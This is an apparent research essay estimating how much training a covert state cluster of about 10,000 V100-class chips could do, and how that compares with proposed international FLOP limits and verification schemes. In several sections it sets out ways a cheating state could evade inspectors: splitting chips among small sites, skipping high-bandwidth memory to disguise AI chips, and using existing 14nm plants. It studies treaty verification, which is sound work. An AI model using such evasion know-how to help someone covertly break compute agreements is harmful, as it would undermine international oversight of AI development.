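Huawei designs its Ascend chips for 7nm-class processes, a generation ahead of the chips considered here, but their production is still the best guide to how fast a country under export controls can make AI hardware. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 of them in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips amount to 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's output. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026), a summary of the same work, puts Nvidia's output at about 25 times Huawei's.

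Tom's Hardware's *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* quotes Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, as saying the company cannot meet demand even in China. A covert programme there would therefore take capacity from companies that badly want it.

Huawei has already moved to smaller dies, which yield better. The Ascend 910C of 2025 has two logic dies of about 665 mm² each, and the Ascend 950 of 2026 has two of about 400 mm². Epoch AI suggests that Huawei made them smaller because it now relies more on SMIC, whose process is less mature than TSMC's. At 0.2 defects per cm², the Poisson formula predicts that 26% of the larger dies and 45% of the smaller ones would have no defects. The change reduced performance. The CFR, an American think tank, notes that Huawei's 2026 chip is less powerful than its predecessor and thinks this may reflect trouble at SMIC.

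Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI sites in China. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, estimated its size for Epoch AI in November 2026, mainly from satellite pictures:

1. They found four buildings with dense cooling equipment on their roofs, and left out others nearby that had too little for AI servers.
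2. They estimated how much heat the equipment could remove, which gave up to 286 megawatts of computing power for the four.
3. They looked for water vapour above the cooling towers and blurred fan blades, which are signs that a building is running. Three of the four had them.
4. They filled the buildings with the chips Huawei was selling four months before each one opened.

The estimate was about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips and 8,000 of the older 910B, or 81,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 36,000 to 141,000. SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest AI data centre, has about 14 times as much computing capacity. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026), a data page about the site, puts the three running buildings at 170 megawatts and $6.4 billion. Land clearing began in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025.

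In peak 16-bit performance, 81,000 H100s equal about 640,000 V100s. Making that many V100s would take nearly 20,000 wafers for the processors, assuming 0.2 defects per cm² and spare blocks on each chip, and 2.6 million memory stacks. Running them would take roughly 210 megawatts if each V100 and its share of a server drew the 330 watts that OpenAI reported for GPT-3. That is only a quarter more than Epoch AI's figure for Horinger, though Epoch's figure is an estimate of capacity and OpenAI's is a rate of power use.

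Horinger is weaker evidence about Chinese manufacturing than its size suggests. A teardown of the 910C, the chip in most of its racks, found logic dies from TSMC and memory from the Korean manufacturers Samsung and SK Hynix. Huawei stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both in 2024 and 2025. The site is evidence that Huawei can design AI chips and can connect and power them by the hundred thousand. Some of the 910Cs there may have SMIC dies, but satellite images can't show how many.

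Reports of large models trained on Chinese chips are also hard to assess. Meituan, a food-delivery company, claims to have trained a one-trillion-parameter model on 50,000 Chinese accelerators, but Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* lists whether it could have done so as an open question.

### Whether memory is the bottleneck

Epoch AI argues that HBM, not logic, limits Huawei's production for now. Chinese companies bought more than 10 million foreign HBM stacks before the United States restricted sales in December 2024, and Epoch expects this stockpile to run out in 2026. The largest Chinese memory maker, CXMT, is only beginning to make HBM in quantity, and its products are two generations behind the best. According to an estimate from the research firm SemiAnalysis that Epoch uses, CXMT was starting about 5,000 HBM wafers a month at the end of 2025 and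 should reach 30,000 by the end of 2026 and 100,000 by the end of 2028.

| Ascend chips in 2026 | Number | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | slower memory, probably not HBM |
| 910C | 430,000 | Korean HBM, stockpiled or smuggled |
| 950DT | 240,000 | Chinese HBM |
| 950DT | 80,000 | smuggled HBM |

If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, Epoch AI estimates, its output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's until 2028.

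That estimate is about competing with Nvidia, and a covert programme could be much smaller. Ten thousand V100s with 16 GB each have 160,000 GB of memory. The 240,000 chips in the table that use Chinese HBM have 96 GB each, or about 23 million GB in total, more than 140 times as much. The smuggled HBM in the last row would be enough for 48 such clusters. The old stockpile would also have been suitable, since much of it was Samsung's HBM2E, which is faster than the V100's memory. Two HBM2E stacks would have roughly the bandwidth of the V100's four. So memory would probably not stop China from making 10,000 or even 50,000 V100-type chips. Memory would start to matter at the size of Horinger, where 2.6 million stacks is a quarter of what Chinese firms had stored.

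SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron lead the market for memory chips, and their governments would presumably enforce an agreement they had signed, so a state with no memory industry would have to smuggle HBM or do without it.

A builder could do without high-bandwidth memory, as Sunway's designers did. This would also remove the need for an interposer, because DDR memory connects to the processor through an ordinary circuit board. The chip would be slower. In the earlier example of a V100 program, 2% of the operations ran at 1 trillion FLOP/s and the rest at 104 trillion, for an average of 34 trillion. If memory bandwidth is what limits the slow 2%, replacing the V100's 900 GB/s with Sunway's 307 GB/s would cut their speed to about 0.34 trillion FLOP/s. Matrix multiplication would run at nearly the same speed, and the average would fall to about 15 trillion.

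On those assumptions, a builder without HBM would need about 23,000 processors to match 10,000 V100s. At 0.2 defects per cm² and with spare blocks, making them would take roughly 700 wafers instead of 310. Logic wafers are the cheapest part of the problem, so the trade looks attractive to a builder with a working 14nm-class process. The drawbacks would be up to 2.3 times the electricity use and a network of more than twice as many chips. BaGuaLu reached 19% of peak performance, which suggests that a large machine of this kind can run tolerably well, at least for a short test.

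Memory without HBM has also improved since Sunway. Huawei's 950PR gets 1.6 TB/s, nearly twice the V100's bandwidth. Epoch AI thinks its memory is a relative of LPDDR, the low-power memory used in phones, but isn't certain, and CXMT may have built something closer to HBM for Huawei. If Epoch is right, a V100-class processor could get all the bandwidth it needs without HBM, though connecting that much ordinary memory to a 12nm chip would take a lot of die area.

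Huawei treats the slower memory as a compromise. It sells the 950PR for *prefill*, the stage in which a model reads its input, and keeps its HBM for the 950DT, which is better at writing the output one token at a time. A cluster without HBM would therefore be at a greater disadvantage in post-training, which generates a lot of text, than in pre-training.

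## What a mature-node cluster could train today

China, at least, could probably make 10,000 processors of the V100's class, with high-bandwidth memory or with something slower. The hardware formula gives the amount of training they could do, once the peak rate and the utilisation are combined into one sustained rate:

training FLOP ≈ chips × sustained rate × time

10,000 chips × 35 trillion FLOP/s × 31.6 million seconds ≈ 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP

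That is one year's work, about 35 times the compute used to train GPT-3. It is a best case because it assumes 35 trillion FLOP/s, the top of the range that measurements on V100s support. It also assumes that the cluster never stops and that using many chips together doesn't slow it down.

### Time to reach a given total

The table uses the same best-case rate for three sizes of cluster.

| Training FLOP | 1,000 V100s | 10,000 V100s | 100,000 V100s |
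|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | 3.3 days | 8 hours | 48 minutes |
| 3.1 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 104 days | 10 days | 1 day |
| 10^24 | 11 months | 33 days | 3.3 days |
| 10^25 | 9 years | 11 months | 33 days |
| 2 × 10^25 (GPT-4, 2023) | 18 years | 22 months | 66 days |
| 5 × 10^26 (Grok 4, 2025) | 450 years | 45 years | 4.5 years |

OpenAI published no compute total for GPT-4, and xAI published none for Grok 4, so those two rows use Epoch AI's estimates.

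The rows for named models give the time to repeat each model's original training computation. Matching a model's performance would take less time, because a state starting now would copy newer training methods. DeepSeek-V3, for example, did better than the original GPT-4 on most public tests with about a seventh of the compute.

The last column is the most speculative. The nearest precedent for 100,000 chips of this class is the BaGuaLu test on 96,000 Sunway processors, which measured speed and did not produce a finished model.

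### Less favourable assumptions

No published V100 run of a language model used more than 3,072 chips, so any figure for the speed lost to communication on 10,000 chips is a guess. The published speeds also leave out the time lost when chips fail.

The next table varies the rate per chip, the share of that rate kept on a large cluster, and the share of days the cluster works. The rates come from the V100 measurements, and both shares are assumptions.

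| 10,000 V100s | Favourable | Middle | Unfavourable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sustained rate per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | 35 | 25 | 20 |
| Share kept on a large cluster | 100% | 85% | 60% |
| Share of time running | 100% | 90% | 80% |
| Resulting rate per chip (trillion FLOP/s) | 35 | 19 | 10 |
| FLOP in a year | 1.1 × 10^25 | 6 × 10^24 | 3 × 10^24 |
| Time to 10^24 | 33 days | 2 months | 4 months |
| Time to 10^25 | 11 months | 20 months | 3.3 years |
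| Time to GPT-4's 2 × 10^25 | 22 months | 3.3 years | 6.6 years |

A state that split its chips among several small sites to hide them would probably fall between the middle and unfavourable columns. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a run that costs 30% more because it is divided among 20 data centres, and think a government determined to cheat would gladly pay the extra.

The two extreme cases differ by a factor of about 3.6. A tenfold change in the number of chips matters more, so an inspector would learn more from counting the chips well than from measuring their speed better.

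The chip could also be better or worse than a V100. A new 12nm design with 8-bit arithmetic might halve the times in the table. A processor with ordinary server memory, like Sunway's, would more than double them.

In the middle case, a year of training would be enough for a model with about 220 billion parameters trained on 4.5 trillion tokens, the best split of compute between parameters and tokens under Hoffmann and colleagues' rule. A builder who wanted a model that was cheaper to run could train 70 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens, which is close to Meta's Llama 3 70B, a widely used open model from 2024.

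### How long a run is worth continuing

The multi-year entries in these tables are arithmetic, not plans. A builder with a fixed set of chips and a fixed deadline has to decide when to start. An early start gives more chip time and a late start gives better methods. Suppose the compute needed for a given result falls by a factor of r each year, and the builder fixes the recipe on the first day. A run that starts T years before the deadline is then worth:

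effective compute ∝ T × r^(−T)

If training methods improve by a factor of r each year, the best run length is T = 1 ÷ ln r years. That is about 11 months if methods improve threefold each year, and a little under 7 months if they improve sixfold. A longer run would finish with a worse model than a shorter one that started later.

About a year is a reasonable upper limit on the length of a training run, roughly twice the 180 days that OpenAI Five trained for. In a year, 10,000 V100s would perform between 3 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP.

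Some agreements researchers have proposed would restrict AI research as well as training. If methods then improved by only 1.3 times a year, the best length for a run would be nearly four years, which would raise the ceiling on what a cluster could train. A research ban would leave a cheating state with worse methods but give it more reason to train for longer.

### DeepSeek-V3 on old chips

DeepSeek-V3 falls within that range. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put its training compute at 3 × 10^24 FLOP and describe the model as near the state of the art in August 2025.

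DeepSeek reported that V3's final training run took about 2.8 million hours on H800 chips. The H800 is a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, with the same peak 16-bit speed but slower links between chips. The Tom's Hardware article *Nvidia decries far-fetched reports of smuggling in face of DeepSeek training reports* puts the run at 2,048 H800s for two months, or about 3 million chip-hours. It attributes the run to R1, the reasoning model DeepSeek built on V3, but the numbers fit V3.

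The simplest conversion to V100s uses the 16-bit peak, by which one H800 equals about eight V100s:

2.8 million × 8 ≈ 22 million V100-hours ≈ 3 months on 10,000 chips

DeepSeek did most of the arithmetic in 8-bit numbers, though, and an H800 is twice as fast in those. The V100 has no 8-bit floating point and would have to use 16 bits throughout, so one H800 replaces about sixteen V100s:

2.8 million × 16 ≈ 45 million V100-hours ≈ 6 months on 10,000 chips

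Both conversions assume that the V100 would reach the same share of its peak as the H800, which the training formula can check. V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses only about 37 billion for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

3.3 × 10^24 FLOP ÷ (2.8 million hours × 3,600 seconds) ≈ 330 trillion FLOP/s per H800

That is a third of the H800's 16-bit peak. A third of the V100's peak would be about 41 trillion FLOP/s, which is above the measured range for language models, so three months is too optimistic. The run would take three and a half months at the table's favourable rate, about six and a half at the middle rate, and 13 at the unfavourable rate.

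The model would fit in memory. At the 9 bytes per parameter that DeepMind needed for Gopher, its 671 billion parameters would take up about 6 terabytes, the capacity of about 380 V100s with 16 GB each. The whole cluster has 160 terabytes, almost the same as the 164 terabytes in DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, which have 80 GB each. The V100s would also have slightly more total memory bandwidth.

The links between servers are a bigger problem, because V3 is a mixture-of-experts model and has to route every token to the right chips. H800 servers commonly have a 400-gigabit network port for each of their eight chips, while Microsoft's 2020 machine had 400 gigabits per server. On a network like Microsoft's, 10,000 V100s would have about 60% of the total network capacity of DeepSeek's cluster. Each copy of the model would also be spread over about five times as many chips, so more of the traffic would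 have to travel between servers. The builder might do better to train a dense model with the same compute and accept a somewhat weaker result.

DeepSeek also had years of practice. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* quotes the founder of DeepSeek's parent company, the investment firm High-Flyer, as saying that the firm had 100 GPUs in 2015 and 1,000 in 2019. The 2.8 million GPU-hours don't include DeepSeek's earlier experiments. A covert team could read DeepSeek's papers but would still need to run some trials of its own.

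A dense model avoids the routing problem. Of the recent models with a full public recipe, the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 32B is probably the most realistic target for a mature-node cluster. Its pre-training took about 43,000 H100-days. If those chips ran at 30 to 43% of peak, the run used 1.1 to 1.6 × 10^24 FLOP, which would take 10,000 V100s two to three months in the middle case.

### The proposed limits

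Negotiators would have to choose a numerical limit, and the existing proposals differ by a factor of a thousand. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for verifying or enforcing AI agreements, four of which set numerical limits: the draft by Scher and colleagues, *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah and colleagues, 2025), *A Narrow Path* (Miotti and colleagues, 2025), and *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025).

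| Proposal | Ban above | Licence or monitoring above | Time for 10,000 V100s to reach the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP, or 16 H100s | 1 to 4 months |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | none listed | 11 months to 3.3 years |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10^27 FLOP, or 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^17 FLOP/s | 90 to 330 years |
| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP, or 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^18 FLOP/s | 90 to 330 years |

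A secret cluster of 10,000 V100s is therefore a serious threat to an agreement with a limit of 10^24 but hardly matters to one with a limit of 10^27. Whether it threatens a limit of 10^25 depends on how well the builder runs it. A cluster of 100,000 chips running at only 60% of the middle rate per chip would pass 10^25 in about three months but need more than 20 years to reach 10^27.

The limits on speed would catch these clusters much earlier. At peak 16-bit speed, 800 V100s reach 10^17 FLOP/s, 8,000 reach 10^18 and 80,000 reach 10^19. A state with 10,000 undeclared V100s would break the licensing rules of both Miotti and Aguirre from the day it connected them, though it would be far below the threshold for either ban. The speed limits also restrict declared clusters, since a run that stayed just under Miotti's 10^19 FLOP/s would take more than three years to reach 10^27 FLOP.

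Scher and colleagues chose a much lower number because they think nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous system. They set the ban slightly below the compute used for near-frontier models such as DeepSeek-V3, to leave room for better algorithms. For models trained before the agreement, they would ban further training above 10^23 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, a developer would have to hand over its code and data, and inspectors from the United States and China would both have to approve the run in writing.

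The draft counts either the actual operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher, so a developer could not halve its total by switching to 8 bits. It does not mention rematerialisation, which repeats operations to save memory and raised Gopher's count by a third, but it counts operations "done", which seems to include repeats. If so, a developer whose chips were short of memory would reach the limit with a smaller model than one whose chips had enough.

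### Sixteen H100s in old chips

The monitoring rule most relevant to old chips, proposed by Scher and colleagues, would require any group of chips with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s to be kept in a declared facility under inspection. It takes 127 V100s to match the combined 16-bit peak of 16 H100s, which is about 15,800 trillion FLOP/s.

The memory rule would usually apply at a lower chip count than the computing-speed rule. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 GB of memory, as much as 80 V100s with 16 GB each or 40 with 32 GB. Sunway's processors have 96 GB each, so 14 would exceed that total, while reaching the computing-speed limit would take nearly 290. The Sunway machine's owner could argue that ordinary server memory is not "accelerator memory", and the draft leaves such details to an annex.

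The same limit allows less training on old chips than on new ones. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running 8-bit operations at half their peak speed, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and 2 years to reach 10^24. At 25 trillion FLOP/s each, 127 V100s would take about 36 days and 10 years to reach the same totals. A state that kept each group of V100s just below the limit would therefore gain very little from any single group. It would have to link dozens of them for a forbidden run, and the draft counts networked groups as one cluster.

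This draft also keeps old chips within its definition of an AI chip. Its "advanced computer chips" include everything made at 28nm or better, and its AI chips include hardware that somebody could effectively repurpose for AI. Koopmanschap and Barten find that monitoring would keep working as limits fall, but they assume a narrower agreement that covers only AI accelerators and leaves out "legacy and general-purpose chips that lack built-in security". V100s are accelerators, but they are old enough to lack most of the security features that newer proposals depend on, so an inspector would have to watch them from outside, with cameras and measurements of network traffic.

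### Whether a factory could stay secret

The usual argument that chipmaking would be hard to do in secret is that the supply chain is too narrow to copy. Scher and colleagues point out that TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips, perhaps two or three plants can run the process behind most AI chips, only ASML makes EUV machines, and two or three companies dominate high-bandwidth memory. They conclude that this chain would be "relatively easy to monitor and hard to clandestinely replicate", but add that China has an emerging chain of its own. The version of their text on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book that argues for a ban on superintelligence, leaves out the point about China.

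Scher and Thiergart counted fewer than 20 factories that matter for AI chips. They also note that many verification methods work only if making AI chips in secret is infeasible.

Koopmanschap and Barten similarly write that covert factories "cannot produce frontier AI chips" today, because such a factory would be too large and complex to build in secret. They expect this to hold for the coming years, but acknowledge that as the compute needed for dangerous capabilities falls, a smaller, simpler factory would be enough, and building one in secret would become feasible.

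The argument depends mostly on the word "frontier". IFP, an American think tank, finds that chip generations stay in use for frontier training for roughly four years, so the V100 was a frontier chip from around 2017 to 2021. But 10,000 V100s would exceed Scher and colleagues' own limit of 10^24 FLOP in a few months, so a cheat would not need frontier chips. Their evidence about EUV machines and TSMC's 5nm plants does not apply to a 14nm-class factory, which uses neither. The high-bandwidth memory and packaging support their conclusion better, since a builder has to obtain them or design around them.

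Koopmanschap and Barten argue persuasively in reply that a secret factory would still be larger and easier to find than the data centre it supplied, so inspectors would miss hidden data centres before they missed hidden factories. A site with 10,000 V100s would draw about 3.6 megawatts, below the 10 megawatts at which they expect satellites to find data centres reliably. A factory with lithography machines, clean rooms and a supply of specialised gases is surely harder to hide than such a site.

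Their reply deals with a secret factory. A state that already has 14nm-class plants making phone or car chips could use those, and would only have to hide what was on the wafers. Ten thousand V100-type processors would take about 400 wafers, allowing for some losses in packaging, which is little more than a day's output for a plant that starts 10,000 wafers a month. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to recognise AI chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and their matrix units. A design with ordinary memory, like Sunway's, would be harder to spot.

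*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists measures that would help monitor chip plants. Inspectors could check that a plant makes only authorised designs, or no more than an agreed number of chips. They could also confirm a shutdown from satellite images and electricity use. The paper also suggests restricting items such as EUV machines and silicon wafers. Restricting EUV machines would not stop production of 14nm-class chips, which can be made without them, and a few hundred wafers missing from a large plant's deliveries would be too few to notice.

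Controls on older lithography machines would matter more, and China already has many of these machines. *The Lithography Loophole* (2026), from the Washington think tank AEI, reports that Chinese firms are starting to make near-frontier chips with several hundred deep ultraviolet machines, at a much higher cost than TSMC's. AEI thinks this fleet will almost certainly be able to print high-end chips by the million. The title shows that AEI wants the "loophole" closed, and its evidence is about an open programme with heavy state support. But that evidence is hard to reconcile with the claim that the supply chain cannot be copied, because China is copying it in public, though slowly and expensively.

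CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that Huawei made about 5% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2025 and that the share will fall to 2% in 2027. This is a large gap for anyone competing with Nvidia. It hardly matters for a secret project, because 10,000 V100s have only as much computing power as 1,250 H100s, and Huawei plans to make about 700 times that in 2026.

A cheating state would find it easier to hide chips it already owns than to make new ones. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. That median is about 500 times the computing power of 10,000 V100s. Using Epoch AI's data, Koopmanschap and Barten find that 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips can be traced to the company that owns them. They think that on the order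 of a million will remain unaccounted for.

This makes a secret mature-node factory a poor choice in the first years of an agreement, but a more attractive one later. Scher and colleagues want their agreement to last for decades if necessary, and they say AI chips last only a few years. Over that time, hidden H100s would wear out, and inspectors would have time to search for them. A state that secretly made 10,000 V100-type chips a year, each lasting five years, would build up a stock of 50,000 and could do about 3 × 10^25 FLOP a year at the middle rate.

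Scher and colleagues plan for slow accumulation. Under their draft, the United States and China would both have to approve any transfer of chipmaking equipment, and they could cap the number of AI chips made each year. Production would stop at any plant that inspectors could not monitor. The restrictions on equipment are stricter than those on chips because a factory keeps producing for many years, and a country might join the agreement, build up an industry and then leave. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the world dismantled its AI chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. A country that kept its 14nm-class plants for other products would have a head start.

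### What "militarily useful" would require

There is no agreed definition of a militarily useful AI model, and training requirements vary widely with the task. Single-purpose systems need little compute. Training CLIP, which matches pictures with captions, took about 3.5 × 10^22 FLOP. Ten thousand V100s would repeat that run in two days, and a thousand would take about three weeks. A similar model trained on satellite photographs could sort images for an army's analysts. Scher and colleagues would allow many narrow systems anyway, and their draft permits exemptions for activities such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology.

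A general model that writes software, reads intercepted messages or plans operations takes more training, but a state could continue training an existing model on its own material. Scher and colleagues count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them free to download. Scher and colleagues set a separate limit of 10^23 FLOP on this further training because no one can recall the released files. In the middle case, 10,000 V100s would pass that limit in six days, and 1,000 would take about two months. For a state that wants a useful model soon, continued training is a far better use of old chips than pre-training, and it needs a much smaller chip production run.

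The cluster might be useful without training anything. Consider an open model with 70 billion parameters, which takes up 140 GB in 16-bit numbers. To write one token, the chips have to read all of that from memory. Sixteen V100s can hold the model and read 14,400 GB a second between them, so they could produce at most about 100 tokens a second for each user:

14,400 GB/s ÷ 140 GB ≈ 100 passes through the model per second

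The same pass can serve perhaps 16 users at once, so 10,000 chips could run roughly 10,000 copies of the model. Real speeds would be lower because the chips also have to exchange data. Even at a quarter of this rate, the copies would amount to a substantial staff of analysts or programmers, and a limit on training FLOP would not restrict this use.

Compute figures also leave out training data. A model that identifies submarines from sound needs recordings of submarines, so two states with identical clusters could end up with very different tools if only one has those recordings.

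Whether the tools are useful also depends on the opponent. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. The AI Futures Project considered a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, at a time when the world had about 200 million, and expected it to progress slowly because compute drives so much of AI progress. A secret cluster of 10,000 V100s would have 1/400 of that project's compute and could not plausibly catch up with a rival that trained freely at the frontier.

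If an agreement held everyone else below 10^24 FLOP, the cheat would no longer be competing with clusters of 100,000 modern chips, and a model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP would have had six times the permitted compute. By one estimate in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a sixfold increase in compute raises capability by about 0.3 units, where one unit is roughly the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5. That advantage equals about a year of improvement in methods. It would probably not be decisive unless the extra compute carried the model past a threshold of ability that nobody had located in advance.

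Scher and colleagues say they would rather limit what a model can do than how many operations went into training it, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training. They use FLOP instead because inspectors can count it. They expect to adjust the FLOP limit as they learn more, and they estimate that the cluster size that needs monitoring falls to a third each year unless research stops too. At that rate, a job that needs 10,000 V100s one year would need about 1,100 two years later, or about 44 wafers' worth.
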